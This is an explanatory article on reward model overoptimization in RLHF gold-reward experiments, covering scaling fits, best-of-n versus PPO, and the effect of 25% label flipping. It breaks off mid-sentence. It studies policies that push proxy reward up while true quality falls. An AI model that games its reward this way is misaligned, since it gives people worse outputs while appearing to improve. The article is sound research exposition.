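# Label noise in gold-reward-model experiments on overoptimization

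## What is a gold-reward experiment, and how does it show overoptimization?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. The language model, called the policy, is then trained to score well on the reward model. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy that optimizes hard enough against it keeps scoring higher after its responses have stopped improving, and often while they get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

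A gold-reward experiment runs the same process but replaces the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold reward model, whose scores are treated as correct by definition. Researchers train other, usually smaller, reward models on its preferences. They then optimize a policy against one of these proxy reward models and track the policy's gold score. The original experiments trained the proxies on error-free labels. Some later ones reverse about a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

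### Preference pairs and the reward model

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks one of them as preferred. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

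Equal scores give 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the pairwise logistic loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over all pairs, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, used this loss on pairs of summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied it to every pair within a ranking of four to nine responses.

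The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change it, so the zero point is arbitrary. A network that has learned nothing assigns each option in a pair a probability of 1/2, which gives a loss of log 2, about 0.693.

### The synthetic setup

Researchers had seen overoptimization before anyone built a gold model. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against one reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked human labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were the opposite of the labelers' choices.

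Human labelers supplied the data for that curve, and each point on it takes labeling time. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted many such curves, precise enough to fit equations to. Because the effects are small and each preference probability takes many labels to estimate, they replaced the labelers with a neural network.

Gao and colleagues started from pretrained GPT-3 models. They fine-tuned a policy (1.2 billion parameters in the main runs) on human-written demonstrations and had it write pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained on real human comparisons. It scored both responses, and the one with the higher score always got the label "preferred", however narrow the margin. This produced 100,000 comparisons.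 Gao and colleagues held out 10% for measuring validation loss and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller proxies that hardly beat chance.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two responses with nearly equal gold scores should each win about half the time. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random this way, but the results were noisier, so they always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. These labels don't show how large the gap in gold scores was, and a proxy trained on them is badly calibrated. They corrected for this after the experiments by rescaling the proxies' outputs against soft labels. They also shifted every reward model so that the initial policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold score of 1 on their plots therefore means one standard deviation above the initial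 policy's average.

Why make the gold model bigger than the proxies? Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, and the gap in size imitates that shortfall. The gold model's own taste matters less than one might expect. Any fixed scoring function could serve as the truth here, provided that the proxies learn it imperfectly and in roughly the way that they would learn human preferences imperfectly. (Whether they do is a separate matter, and Gao and colleagues list it among their limitations.)

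### Two ways to optimize against a proxy

Best-of-n (BoN) is the simpler method. It draws n responses from the policy, scores them all with the proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score. It involves no retraining, but the responses it keeps follow a different distribution from the policy's original one, and the difference grows with n.

The usual measure of the move is the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* has a helpful special case: if one keeps drawing until a response lands in some chosen subset, the KL divergence is the negative log of that subset's probability. For best-of-n the standard formula, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote, is

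KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If all possible responses are ranked by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, the rank u of a single draw is uniformly distributed, and the rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the log of that density over best-of-n draws, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

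Coste and colleagues used values of n up to 12,500. The log of 12,500 is 9.43, and subtracting the fraction, which is almost 1, gives about 8.4 nats. In the subset example, this is equivalent to requiring a response from a class that contains one in 4,600 responses. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues roughly 700 hours of A100 GPU time. Each further nat multiplies n, and therefore the compute, by about 2.7, so best-of-n curves tend to stop between 8 and 10 nats.

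The formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence, not its exact value, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, whose true divergence can never exceed log 2 even though the formula grows without limit as n increases. The discrepancy arises because the derivation above assumes that no two draws are the same. The error is small for long responses, since each one is very improbable, but it may not be small for prompts with short factual answers. Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues both plot the formula's value, so their horizontal axes are consistent with each other.

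One prompt from the 2022 experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how erratically the gold score can change with n on a single prompt. The proxy had 12 million parameters. With n = 10, the response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. The curves become clean only after averaging over many prompts and over many subsets of the sampled responses. An unbiased estimator does the averaging over subsets, using one large pool of responses to estimate the expected gold score for every smaller n. It weights each response's gold score by the probability that the response has the highest proxy score in a random subset of that size.

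The other method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the proxy scores it, and PPO nudges the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely, over thousands of small steps. In ordinary RLHF the reward also contains a KL penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − κ·log[π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)],

where π is the current policy, π_init the initial one, and κ the strength of the penalty. (The papers write β for it, a letter that the fitted curves need.) Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model trained.

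Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their PPO runs except one group, in which they varied it. In that group, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, much like ending training early. They warn that this finding could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a given gain, so KL is not a fair way to compare the two methods. Best-of-n at n = 60,000 reaches about 10 nats, while Coste and colleagues cut off their PPO plots at 150. A peak at 8 nats, for example, can't be interpreted without knowing which method produced it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO peaked at a higher gold score.

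### The fitted curves and their peaks

With d = √KL as the measure of distance, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with separate values of α and β for each method and each proxy. These are empirical fits; no theory produced them. The best-of-n form has the better credentials of the two. Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the form held. The reinforcement learning form has a known defect, an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the origin. They kept it because a version with log(1 + d), which repairs the slope, extrapolated substantially worse.

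Dividing both sides by d shows what the two coefficients measure. For best-of-n, the average gold gain per unit of distance is α − βd. So α is the gain per unit at the very start, while the proxy is still a good guide, and β is how much the average falls with each further unit of distance. For reinforcement learning, the average gain is α − β log d. Here α is the average gain at d = 1, and the average falls by β each time the distance grows by a factor of e. In both cases, a larger β means the proxy breaks down faster as optimization continues. Gao and colleagues connect this interpretation to the different forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

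The gold-reward peak follows by setting the derivative to zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, which gives

d* = α/(2β), with height R(d*) = α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height R(d*) = βd*.

The KL divergence at the peak is d* squared. (One figure caption in the 2022 paper labels the maximum best-of-n gold score as α/2β. That is the peak's location, and the height is α²/4β.)

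Invented numbers show how sensitive the peak is to the coefficients. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400, and its height is 1.25. Raising β to 0.25 lowers the height to 1.0 and moves the peak to 4 nats, where n is about 150. A 25% increase in β therefore reduces the optimal number of samples to about a tenth of what it was. The reinforcement learning peak is even more sensitive because its position depends exponentially on α/β. If that ratio falls from 4 to 3, the peak moves from about 400 nats to about 55.

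In Gao and colleagues' fits, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as proxies grew. For PPO, a single value of α fit all proxy sizes and only β changed. The gold reward therefore peaked later and higher with larger proxies. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular.

These 2022 results cover one family of models, and later papers have extended them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and the form d(α − β log d) again fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward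 Optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They examined the effect of the amount of data, which the 2022 paper had left unresolved, and found that the peak gold gain grows as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fits only slightly better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but the difference is clearer for the 4-billion-parameter proxy. They also derive an upper bound on the gold gain, proportional to the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and (roughly) log M. This bound explains the initial rise with √KL and the limit set by the data, but not the fall after the peak.

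Coste and colleagues reproduced the 2022 pattern with open models. Their policies and proxies came from the Pythia family, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. The peak formula shows why overoptimization can be hard to see in their best-of-n runs. At n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, the distance d is only 2.9, so a peak falls inside the plot only if α/β is below 5.8. In the first invented example above, the ratio is 5, and the gold score at n = 12,500 would have fallen less than 3% from its maximum. A curve that is still rising at that point may not have reached its peak. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in this range with error-free labels, and they ran the best-of-n part of the reproduction with a quarter of the labels flipped.

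## Why flip a quarter of the labels?

A gold reward model always ranks a given pair of responses the same way, but human annotators often disagree with each other, and one annotator may answer differently a week later. Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the gold labels to imitate this inconsistency, and they justified the figure by citing agreement rates of 60–75% among human annotators. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had already flipped simulated preferences 25% of the time in *AlpacaFarm*. They chose that rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimization.

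### Where the number came from

Work on noisy simulated preferences predates both papers. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) mentions B-Pref, a 2021 robotics framework in which Lee and colleagues also assumed that a gold reward model was available. The language-model experiments started without noise. Gao and colleagues gave up randomly drawn labels (Bradley–Terry sampling) to get cleaner curves, though they may still have thought human labels contained errors.

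Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm for a different purpose. They wanted researchers to be able to compare training methods using cheap simulated feedback and get the same ranking that human feedback would have given. Their labels come from commercial language models prompted to choose between two responses, not from a reward model. The simplest version, a single GPT-4 prompt, agreed with human annotators about as often as the humans agreed with each other (65% against 66%).

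A simulated annotator can disagree with people either because it consistently applies a different standard or because it is inconsistent. A reward model can learn any consistent standard fairly easily. To measure inconsistency, Dubois and colleagues compared one annotation with the majority vote of three others from the same source. Human annotations differed from the human majority 35% of the time, while annotations from the GPT-4 prompt differed from their own majority only 10% of the time.

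They added variability in two stages. First, they used a pool of 13 simulated annotators to imitate differences between people. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format, worked examples and the number of pairs the model judged at once. One GPT-4 annotator was told to prefer long responses, and another to prefer short ones. Second, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the inconsistency of a single person.

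By Dubois and colleagues' own measure, the flips raised disagreement past the human level. An annotation from the pool differed from the pool's majority 26% of the time without flips and 43% with them, while the human figure was 35%. Dubois and colleagues describe the result as close to human variance, which it is, but the pool was about equally close before the flips.

The researchers chose the 25% flip rate to reproduce the overoptimization seen with real human feedback, rather than estimating it from human errors. In an appendix, they trained reward models at flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35% and ran best-of-n against each. The lowest rate at which the simulated version overoptimized was 25%. This is a defensible way to build a simulator, but it makes the number weak evidence about how often human labels are wrong.

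Nor did they recommend the noise to anyone training a model for actual use. A policy that they trained with PPO on the noisy pool won 43% of human comparisons against Davinci003, slightly less than the 44% of the model it started from. A policy trained on the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. (The two sources of labels differ in more than the flips, so the noise may not account for the whole gap.)

Later in 2023, Coste and colleagues introduced the 25% rate to the gold-reward-model setup. Their instructions and gold model already came from AlpacaFarm, whose developers had trained that model on human preferences. In the main text, they say they added noise for realism. Their second reason was that overoptimization was hard to see in their best-of-n runs without noise, and they cite the AlpacaFarm appendix to support this. They also ran one check at 35%.

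### A flip rate is not a disagreement rate

Coste and colleagues write that human annotators often disagree around 25% of the time or more, and they mislabel 25% of the dataset to simulate this. But a flip rate is how often one annotator's label differs from the truth, which is not the same as how often two annotators disagree with each other.

Suppose that every pair has one correct answer and that each annotator gets it wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − ε)², or if both are wrong, which has probability ε². (There are only two options, so two wrong answers are always the same answer.) Therefore

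P(agree) = (1 − ε)² + ε².

At ε = 0.25, the probability that two annotators agree is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. A 25% flip rate therefore simulates annotators who disagree with each other 37.5% of the time.

To go in the other direction, write D for the disagreement rate. Then D = 2ε(1 − ε), and solving for the smaller root gives

ε = (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2.

For D = 0.25 the result is 0.146, so annotators who disagree on a quarter of all pairs are each wrong on only about 15% of the full set.

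The 60–75% agreement range that Coste and colleagues quote corresponds to flip rates from about 28% down to 15%. Their 25% flip rate is within that range, toward the noisy end, but it doesn't follow from 25% disagreement, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 15%.

AlpacaFarm's figure of 66% for human agreement needs a separate calculation, because it compares one annotator with the majority vote of three others. A majority is right more often than an individual. At ε = 0.25, the probability that at least two of three annotators are right is

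0.75³ + 3 × 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.844.

The held-out annotator and the majority are both right with probability 0.75 × 0.844 = 0.633, and both wrong with probability 0.25 × 0.156 = 0.039. Together that makes 67%, very near the 66% that Dubois and colleagues measured. The same formulas give these values at other flip rates:

| Flip rate ε | Two annotators agree | One annotator agrees with a majority of three others |
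|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 88% |
| 14.6% | 75% | 81% |
| 20% | 68% | 74% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 67% |
| 27.6% | 60% | 64% |
| 35% | 54.5% | 57% |

A 25% flip rate is a reasonable match for AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers if the flips are the only source of error. That is true in the gold setup, where the labels start out perfect, but AlpacaFarm adds its flips to labels from 13 annotators who already differ from one another.

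The table makes it possible to estimate how much that adds. Without flips, an annotation from the pool agreed with the pool's majority 74% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 20%. After flipping, the wrong labels are three quarters of the 20% that were wrong before, plus one quarter of the 80% that were right:

0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.35.

At an error rate of 35%, the table predicts 57% agreement with the majority, or 43% disagreement, which is the figure Dubois and colleagues report for the pool with flips. This suggests that the arithmetic is roughly sound for simulated annotators, though one match doesn't prove the model right.

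"25% label noise" means a total error rate of about 25% in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, but about 35% in AlpacaFarm. To match the human figure, the AlpacaFarm pool would have needed a flip rate of only about 10%, well below 17.5%, a rate at which Dubois and colleagues saw no overoptimization.

Other papers also blur the distinction between disagreement and error. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* lists "noise" rates from earlier work, including 19–37% for human judgments on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. If those are rates of disagreement between two annotators, the error rates are about 11–25%. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites that paper and two others to support the claim that noise corrupts 20–40% of open-source preference data and that many of the labels contradict what people prefer. If the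 underlying figures measure disagreement, this claim makes the data look considerably worse than they are.

All of these conversions depend on errors being independent and equally likely on every pair, and on each pair having one true answer. Errors are not independent when annotators share a bias. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, for example, chose the longer response 62% of the time. If some of those choices were mistakes, many annotators made the same ones, and their agreement rate doesn't reflect all of their error.

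Errors that concentrate on close pairs change the result even more. In an extreme case, half the pairs are so close that everyone guesses, and the other half are obvious. Annotators then make errors on 25% of pairs on average. They also disagree on 25%, because two guesses differ half the time. Coste and colleagues would be right to equate the disagreement rate with the error rate in this case, but uniform flips would spread the errors over all pairs instead of only the close ones. When people want different things from a response, a label can also be one person's honest preference and still count as an error under the model.

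### How the flips are made

Dubois and colleagues replaced each of the simulated annotator's choices, with probability 0.5, with the toss of a fair coin. Half of those tosses match the choice the annotator would have made, so the flip rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. This cut the cost of 1,000 labels from $12 to $6, because nobody has to pay a language model to judge a pair whose label will come from a coin toss.

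Flipping a random quarter of the labels is statistically the same as replacing a random half of them with coin tosses. In general, a flip rate of ε is equivalent to replacing a share 2ε of the labels with coin tosses, so at a flip rate of 50% every label would be random and there would be nothing to learn from them.

For evaluation, they used the pool without flips. If a model's true win rate is p, flipping a quarter of the judgments would turn it into

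0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p,

which moves every win rate closer to 50% but leaves the order of the models unchanged. The gold experiments treat evaluation in the same way. Coste and colleagues flipped labels in the data that the proxies learned from, and then judged the optimized policies by their unaltered gold scores.

The researchers flipped the labels on 25% of about 46,000 preference pairs, or about 11,500. They don't say that the flips depended on the gap between the two gold scores, so each pair was presumably equally likely to be flipped. Whether they flipped exactly a quarter of the pairs or flipped each one with probability 0.25 makes no practical difference, since chance would typically change the total by only about 90.

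It matters more whether the flips stay the same throughout training. Coste and colleagues made one clean dataset and one noisy one, and trained each proxy for five epochs (passes through the data). This suggests that each proxy trained on the noisy dataset saw the same wrong labels in every pass. If they had drawn new flips for each pass, about 90% of the pairs would have had the correct label in at least three of the five passes, and much of the noise would have averaged out.

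All members of an ensemble also trained on the same data, with the same flipped labels, so their disagreement can't come from having seen different wrong labels. The documentation of *llm optimization*, the code released with the paper, is consistent with this. Each member has its own random seed, which controls the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

Coste and colleagues don't state whether they also flipped labels in the validation set, the held-out pairs on which they measured the proxies' accuracy. They report validation accuracies between 60% and 75%. If a quarter of the validation labels were flipped, a proxy that agrees with the gold model on a share a of the pairs would score 0.25 + 0.5a on average, so even a perfect proxy would reach only 75%. The top of the reported range therefore almost certainly comes from clean validation labels. But the range covers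 both noisy and noiseless runs. For a noisy run, an accuracy of 60% could mean that the proxy agrees with the gold model on 60% of pairs or, if the validation labels were flipped, on 70%. The documentation of *llm optimization* describes the released preference data as labeled by the gold model and lists no setting for label noise, so anyone who repeats the noisy runs with that data has to decide which labels to flip.

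## How do flipped labels change the reward model?

Flipped labels shrink the gaps between a proxy's scores, which does not by itself change how the proxy ranks responses. They also make each label less informative, which leads to ranking errors when data are limited. Best-of-n and PPO then select for those errors.

### With unlimited data

With error-free gold labels, the best prediction is that the preferred response wins with probability 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this requires an infinite score gap, so training can keep widening the gap and the loss can approach zero.

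Flips at a rate of ε turn a win probability of p into

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

For p = 1 this is 1 − ε. At a 25% flip rate the best prediction is therefore 0.75, and the matching score gap is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.1. The loss at that prediction is

−0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 ≈ 0.56 nats,

and on new pairs no proxy can do better on average. Perfect knowledge of the gold ranking now improves on the 0.693 of an untrained proxy by only 0.13 nats. At a 35% flip rate the improvement is less than 0.05.

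The scores don't have to shrink if the training loss accounts for the flips. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) converts the model's prediction from p to p̃ before comparing it with the label, so the model can keep predicting p. The paper proves that, with enough data, this recovers the same parameters as training on clean labels. Coste and colleagues don't report using such a correction.

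A proxy trained with the ordinary loss can't give every pair a gap of 1.1. If the gold model ranks A above B and B above C, gaps of 1.1 between neighbors add up to 2.2 between A and C. That corresponds to a 90% chance of A winning, but A wins only 75% of the time after some labels are flipped. The proxy's loss therefore stays slightly above 0.56.

The compromise still puts the responses in the right order, provided that both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same policy and the network is flexible enough to score every response separately. At the best fit, the proxy's predicted win rate for a response, averaged over its opponents, equals the response's actual win rate in the labels. That rate is ε + (1 − 2ε)u, where u is the share of responses with a lower gold score. It rises with u as long as ε is below one half, so a higher gold score always means a higher proxy score.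 (The independent draws matter. A response that mostly faced weak opponents would still win only 75% of the time, and the proxy could underrate it even with unlimited data.)

Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so in this idealized case it would pick the same responses with or without flipped labels. Gao and colleagues likewise note that their own recalibration, which multiplies a proxy's scores by a constant, doesn't affect best-of-n.

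Experiments with real networks suggest that much of the ranking survives label noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for five epochs on graded human preferences, with half of the labels replaced by random ones, which would flip 25% of two-way labels. The model still chose the better response in 76% of the pairs on RewardBench and 63% on RM-Bench, two tests for reward models, which the paper calls a moderate drop. With all labels random, the results were 53% and 45%. However, these tests use ordinary responses, and a proxy can rank those well but still fail on responses that an optimizer has picked for their high scores.

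### With a limited number of labels

A proxy rarely trains on the same pair of responses more than a few times, so it has to learn from features that many pairs share. Suppose responses with a worked example win 55% of their comparisons against responses without one. Flipping 25% of the labels lowers this to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 52.5%, which halves their advantage over an even split from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

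The sampling error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n for n labels. For the advantage to be twice the sampling error takes 400 clean labels, or 1,600 flipped ones. In general the flips multiply the signal by 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of

1/(1 − 2ε)²,

which is 4 at a 25% flip rate and about 11 at 35%.

By this rule, the 46,000 labels that Coste and colleagues used carry about as much information at a 25% flip rate as 11,500 clean ones. (The number of flipped labels is also 11,500, but this is a coincidence.) Flipping 25% of the labels is equivalent to replacing half of them with coin tosses. Anyone who could find and delete the coin tosses would have 23,000 clean labels left, but training on them as well halves that to the equivalent of 11,500. At a 35% flip rate, the equivalent is about 4,100 clean labels.

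This approximation works best for weak features. If a feature wins 95% of its clean comparisons, the same calculation gives about 16 noisy labels to replace one clean label. That ratio is much worse than 4, but 16 labels are easy to get, and it is the weak and rare features that need most of a dataset.

Im and Li (*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, 2025) derived the same dependence on the flip rate for methods that train a policy directly on preferences. When the two classes of examples are hard to separate, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the flip rate and γ measures how tightly the examples in each class cluster. When the classes are well separated and data are plentiful, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate approaches 50%.

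They tested this on sets of statements that do or do not express a particular attitude, flipping from 0 to 50% of the labels. Llama-3.1-8B kept its accuracy up to higher flip rates on "willingness to make acausal trades" than on "desire to remove safety precautions". It separates positive and negative statements well on the first, and less than a third as widely on the second. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter model on both. Most proxies in gold-reward experiments are far smaller than 3 billion parameters, so the same flip rate may reduce their accuracy more, although comparing free-form responses is a different task from classifying statements. Aouad and colleagues also suspect, from their noisy runs, that proxies need more comparisons before the noise averages out.

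Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 clean comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them barely raised the gold score. Above that threshold, more data brought higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Larger proxies didn't cross the threshold with noticeably less data, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the threshold could be an artifact of the setup.

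If the effective-sample rule holds there too, a 25% flip rate would raise the threshold from 2,000 comparisons to about 8,000, and a 35% rate would raise it to about 22,000. The full dataset of 46,000 exceeds both thresholds. A smaller dataset with flipped labels could fall below its threshold, and its proxy would then be nearly useless instead of just less accurate.

Gao and colleagues also guessed that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their sizes and amounts of data, and found weak evidence for this. If it's true, one could estimate the damage from flips by measuring each proxy's loss on clean pairs, without optimizing any policy. The scores would need rescaling first, because a proxy that ranks every pair correctly but gives the better response a probability of only 0.75 each time has a clean loss of 0.29, due entirely to its small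 score gaps.

### Memorizing the wrong labels

The effective-sample rule assumes that the proxy uses each label once, as a separate piece of evidence. When a network trains for several epochs, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, it can also memorize individual labels.

For each pair, the loss pushes on the score gap with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the proxy gives to the labeled winner. Suppose 25% of labels are flipped and the proxy gives the truly better response a probability of 0.75. A correct label then widens the gap with strength 0.25, while a flipped label narrows it with strength 0.75. Correct labels are three times as common, so these effects cancel on average. In the first epoch, the proxy cannot distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. From the second epoch on, it can lower its loss further by memorizing the labels of particular pairs, including the wrong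 ones. At this flip rate, a training loss well below 0.56 is therefore a sign of memorization.

When labels are flipped, about a quarter of the answers the proxy reward model memorizes are wrong, whereas memorizing clean labels at least gives the right answers for those pairs. To memorize a pair, the proxy must also rely on some feature of its text, so other responses with that feature can get wrong scores too.

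Extra epochs don't make up for missing data. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests with clean labels, four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, hardly better than the 0.686 from a single pass, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The extra passes didn't change the gold score. But repetition can do harm. Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025), which describes its language model of that name, that reward models memorized so heavily that their performance collapsed in a second epoch on the same data. Cohere trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples and then switched to about 350,000 better ones. Coste and colleagues' proxies still beat chance after five epochs, so they evidently did not collapse, but they may have memorized to a lesser degree.

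Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization pair by pair. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets of human preference data, so that each pair was in the training set 20 times and held out 5 times. The difference in how well the model predicts the pair in the two cases shows how much it has memorized. Most pairs were easier to predict after training on them, and the effect grew with how strongly people preferred one response to the other. This isn't what one would expect if the models were mostly memorizing annotators' mistakes, which should be more common on close pairs. (In one of the two datasets the training objective itself included the strength of preference, which may explain part of the result. The pattern also appeared in the other dataset, where it did not.)

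Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models readily learned that people prefer longer and more compliant responses, but had to memorize the pairs that broke this pattern. The network can't distinguish a flipped label from such an exception. Uniform flips affect pairs with a clear winner as often as close ones, so they create many exceptions that no rule about quality could explain, and the network can fit these only by memorizing them. This is an extrapolation, because the study used the original human labels and added no flips.

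Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, flipped some training labels and tested on clean ones. They trained small networks on fixed embeddings of single responses, not on pairs. On all three datasets, ordinary training had a higher squared error than every method designed for noisy labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the error was 0.089 with ordinary training and 0.057 with their own method, which leaves out examples whose labels don't fit those of similar responses.

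Pan and colleagues attribute this to memorization and support the claim by splitting the expected loss into a part from correct labels and a part from wrong ones:

(1 − ρ) × (loss on the true label) + ρ × (loss on wrong labels),

with ρ as the chance that a label is wrong. Minimizing the total, they argue, forces the model to fit the errors. But the formula doesn't show this. For two-way labels and a constant ρ of 25%, a prediction of 0.75 for the true label minimizes the total, and a model that predicts this for every example has memorized nothing. It would still have a squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625 on clean labels. Some of the error that Pan and colleagues measured may therefore be shrinkage of this kind, which leaves the ranking intact.

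### Smaller gaps and the KL penalty

Shrinkage can matter in PPO even when the ranking is perfect, because the KL penalty is measured against the size of the reward. With a penalty of strength κ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_init(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ).

Halving every score has the same effect as doubling κ.

Suppose κ is 1 and the initial policy writes two responses equally often. If their scores differ by 3, the best policy writes the better one 95% of the time and moves 0.50 nats from its starting point. If flips have reduced the gap to 1.1, the best policy writes the better one 75% of the time and moves only 0.13 nats. Both proxies rank the responses correctly, but the penalty keeps the policy much closer to its starting point in the noisy case.

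No fixed factor converts one penalty into the other. With clean labels, the score gap has no finite optimum, so its size depends on how long training runs and on other settings. Memorization counteracts shrinkage, because a proxy needs large gaps to reproduce its training labels confidently. One can compare the proxies fairly by rescaling them so that their scores have the same spread on the initial policy's responses.

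A difference in reward scale between clean and noisy proxies hardly matters in Gao and colleagues' main runs, which had no KL penalty, because, as they note, the Adam optimizer is insensitive to the scale of the loss. Coste and colleagues used KL penalties of up to 0.2, so a difference in scale would affect their PPO results unless rescaling had removed it. A noisy proxy with small gaps between its scores could then appear to cause less overoptimization only because the penalty stopped the policy sooner.

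### From wrong labels to wrong scores

Flipped labels change the proxy during training, rather than adding a new random error each time it scores a response. Errors that changed from one score to the next would be fairly harmless in PPO, because it averages over many thousands of scores and they would mostly cancel.

A trained proxy has fixed weights, so it gives the same response the same score every time. Random noise in the training labels therefore becomes a fixed error in the proxy's scores, which are too high for some responses and too low for others. Similar responses tend to have similar errors. Best-of-n favors responses that the proxy scores too high, and PPO makes them more likely with each step. Further sampling doesn't average the error away.

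Flipped labels are most likely to mislead the proxy about rare features. Suppose a feature distinguishes the two responses in only 100 of the training pairs, and the gold model favors it 60% of the time. With clean labels, there is about a 2% chance that most of the 100 labels go against the feature. With a 25% flip rate, the chance is about 13%. If that happened, a proxy that relied on those labels would penalize a feature that the gold model favors. It could likewise reward one that the gold model penalizes. If the feature distinguished the responses in 10,000 pairs, the chance of a misleading majority would be negligible with or without flips.

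Optimization can make rare features common. With n = 1,000, best-of-n can usually find a response with a feature that appears in one response out of 300, and if the proxy overrates that feature enough, most selected responses will have it. The error has little effect on validation accuracy because the feature is as rare in the held-out pairs as in the training data.

### Why a shortfall is not yet a decline

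The simplest model of a proxy with errors is regressional Goodhart. The proxy score X̂ is the gold score X plus an independent error Z. For each response the error is fixed, and it varies from one response to another. If X and Z are both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score of a response with proxy score x̂ is

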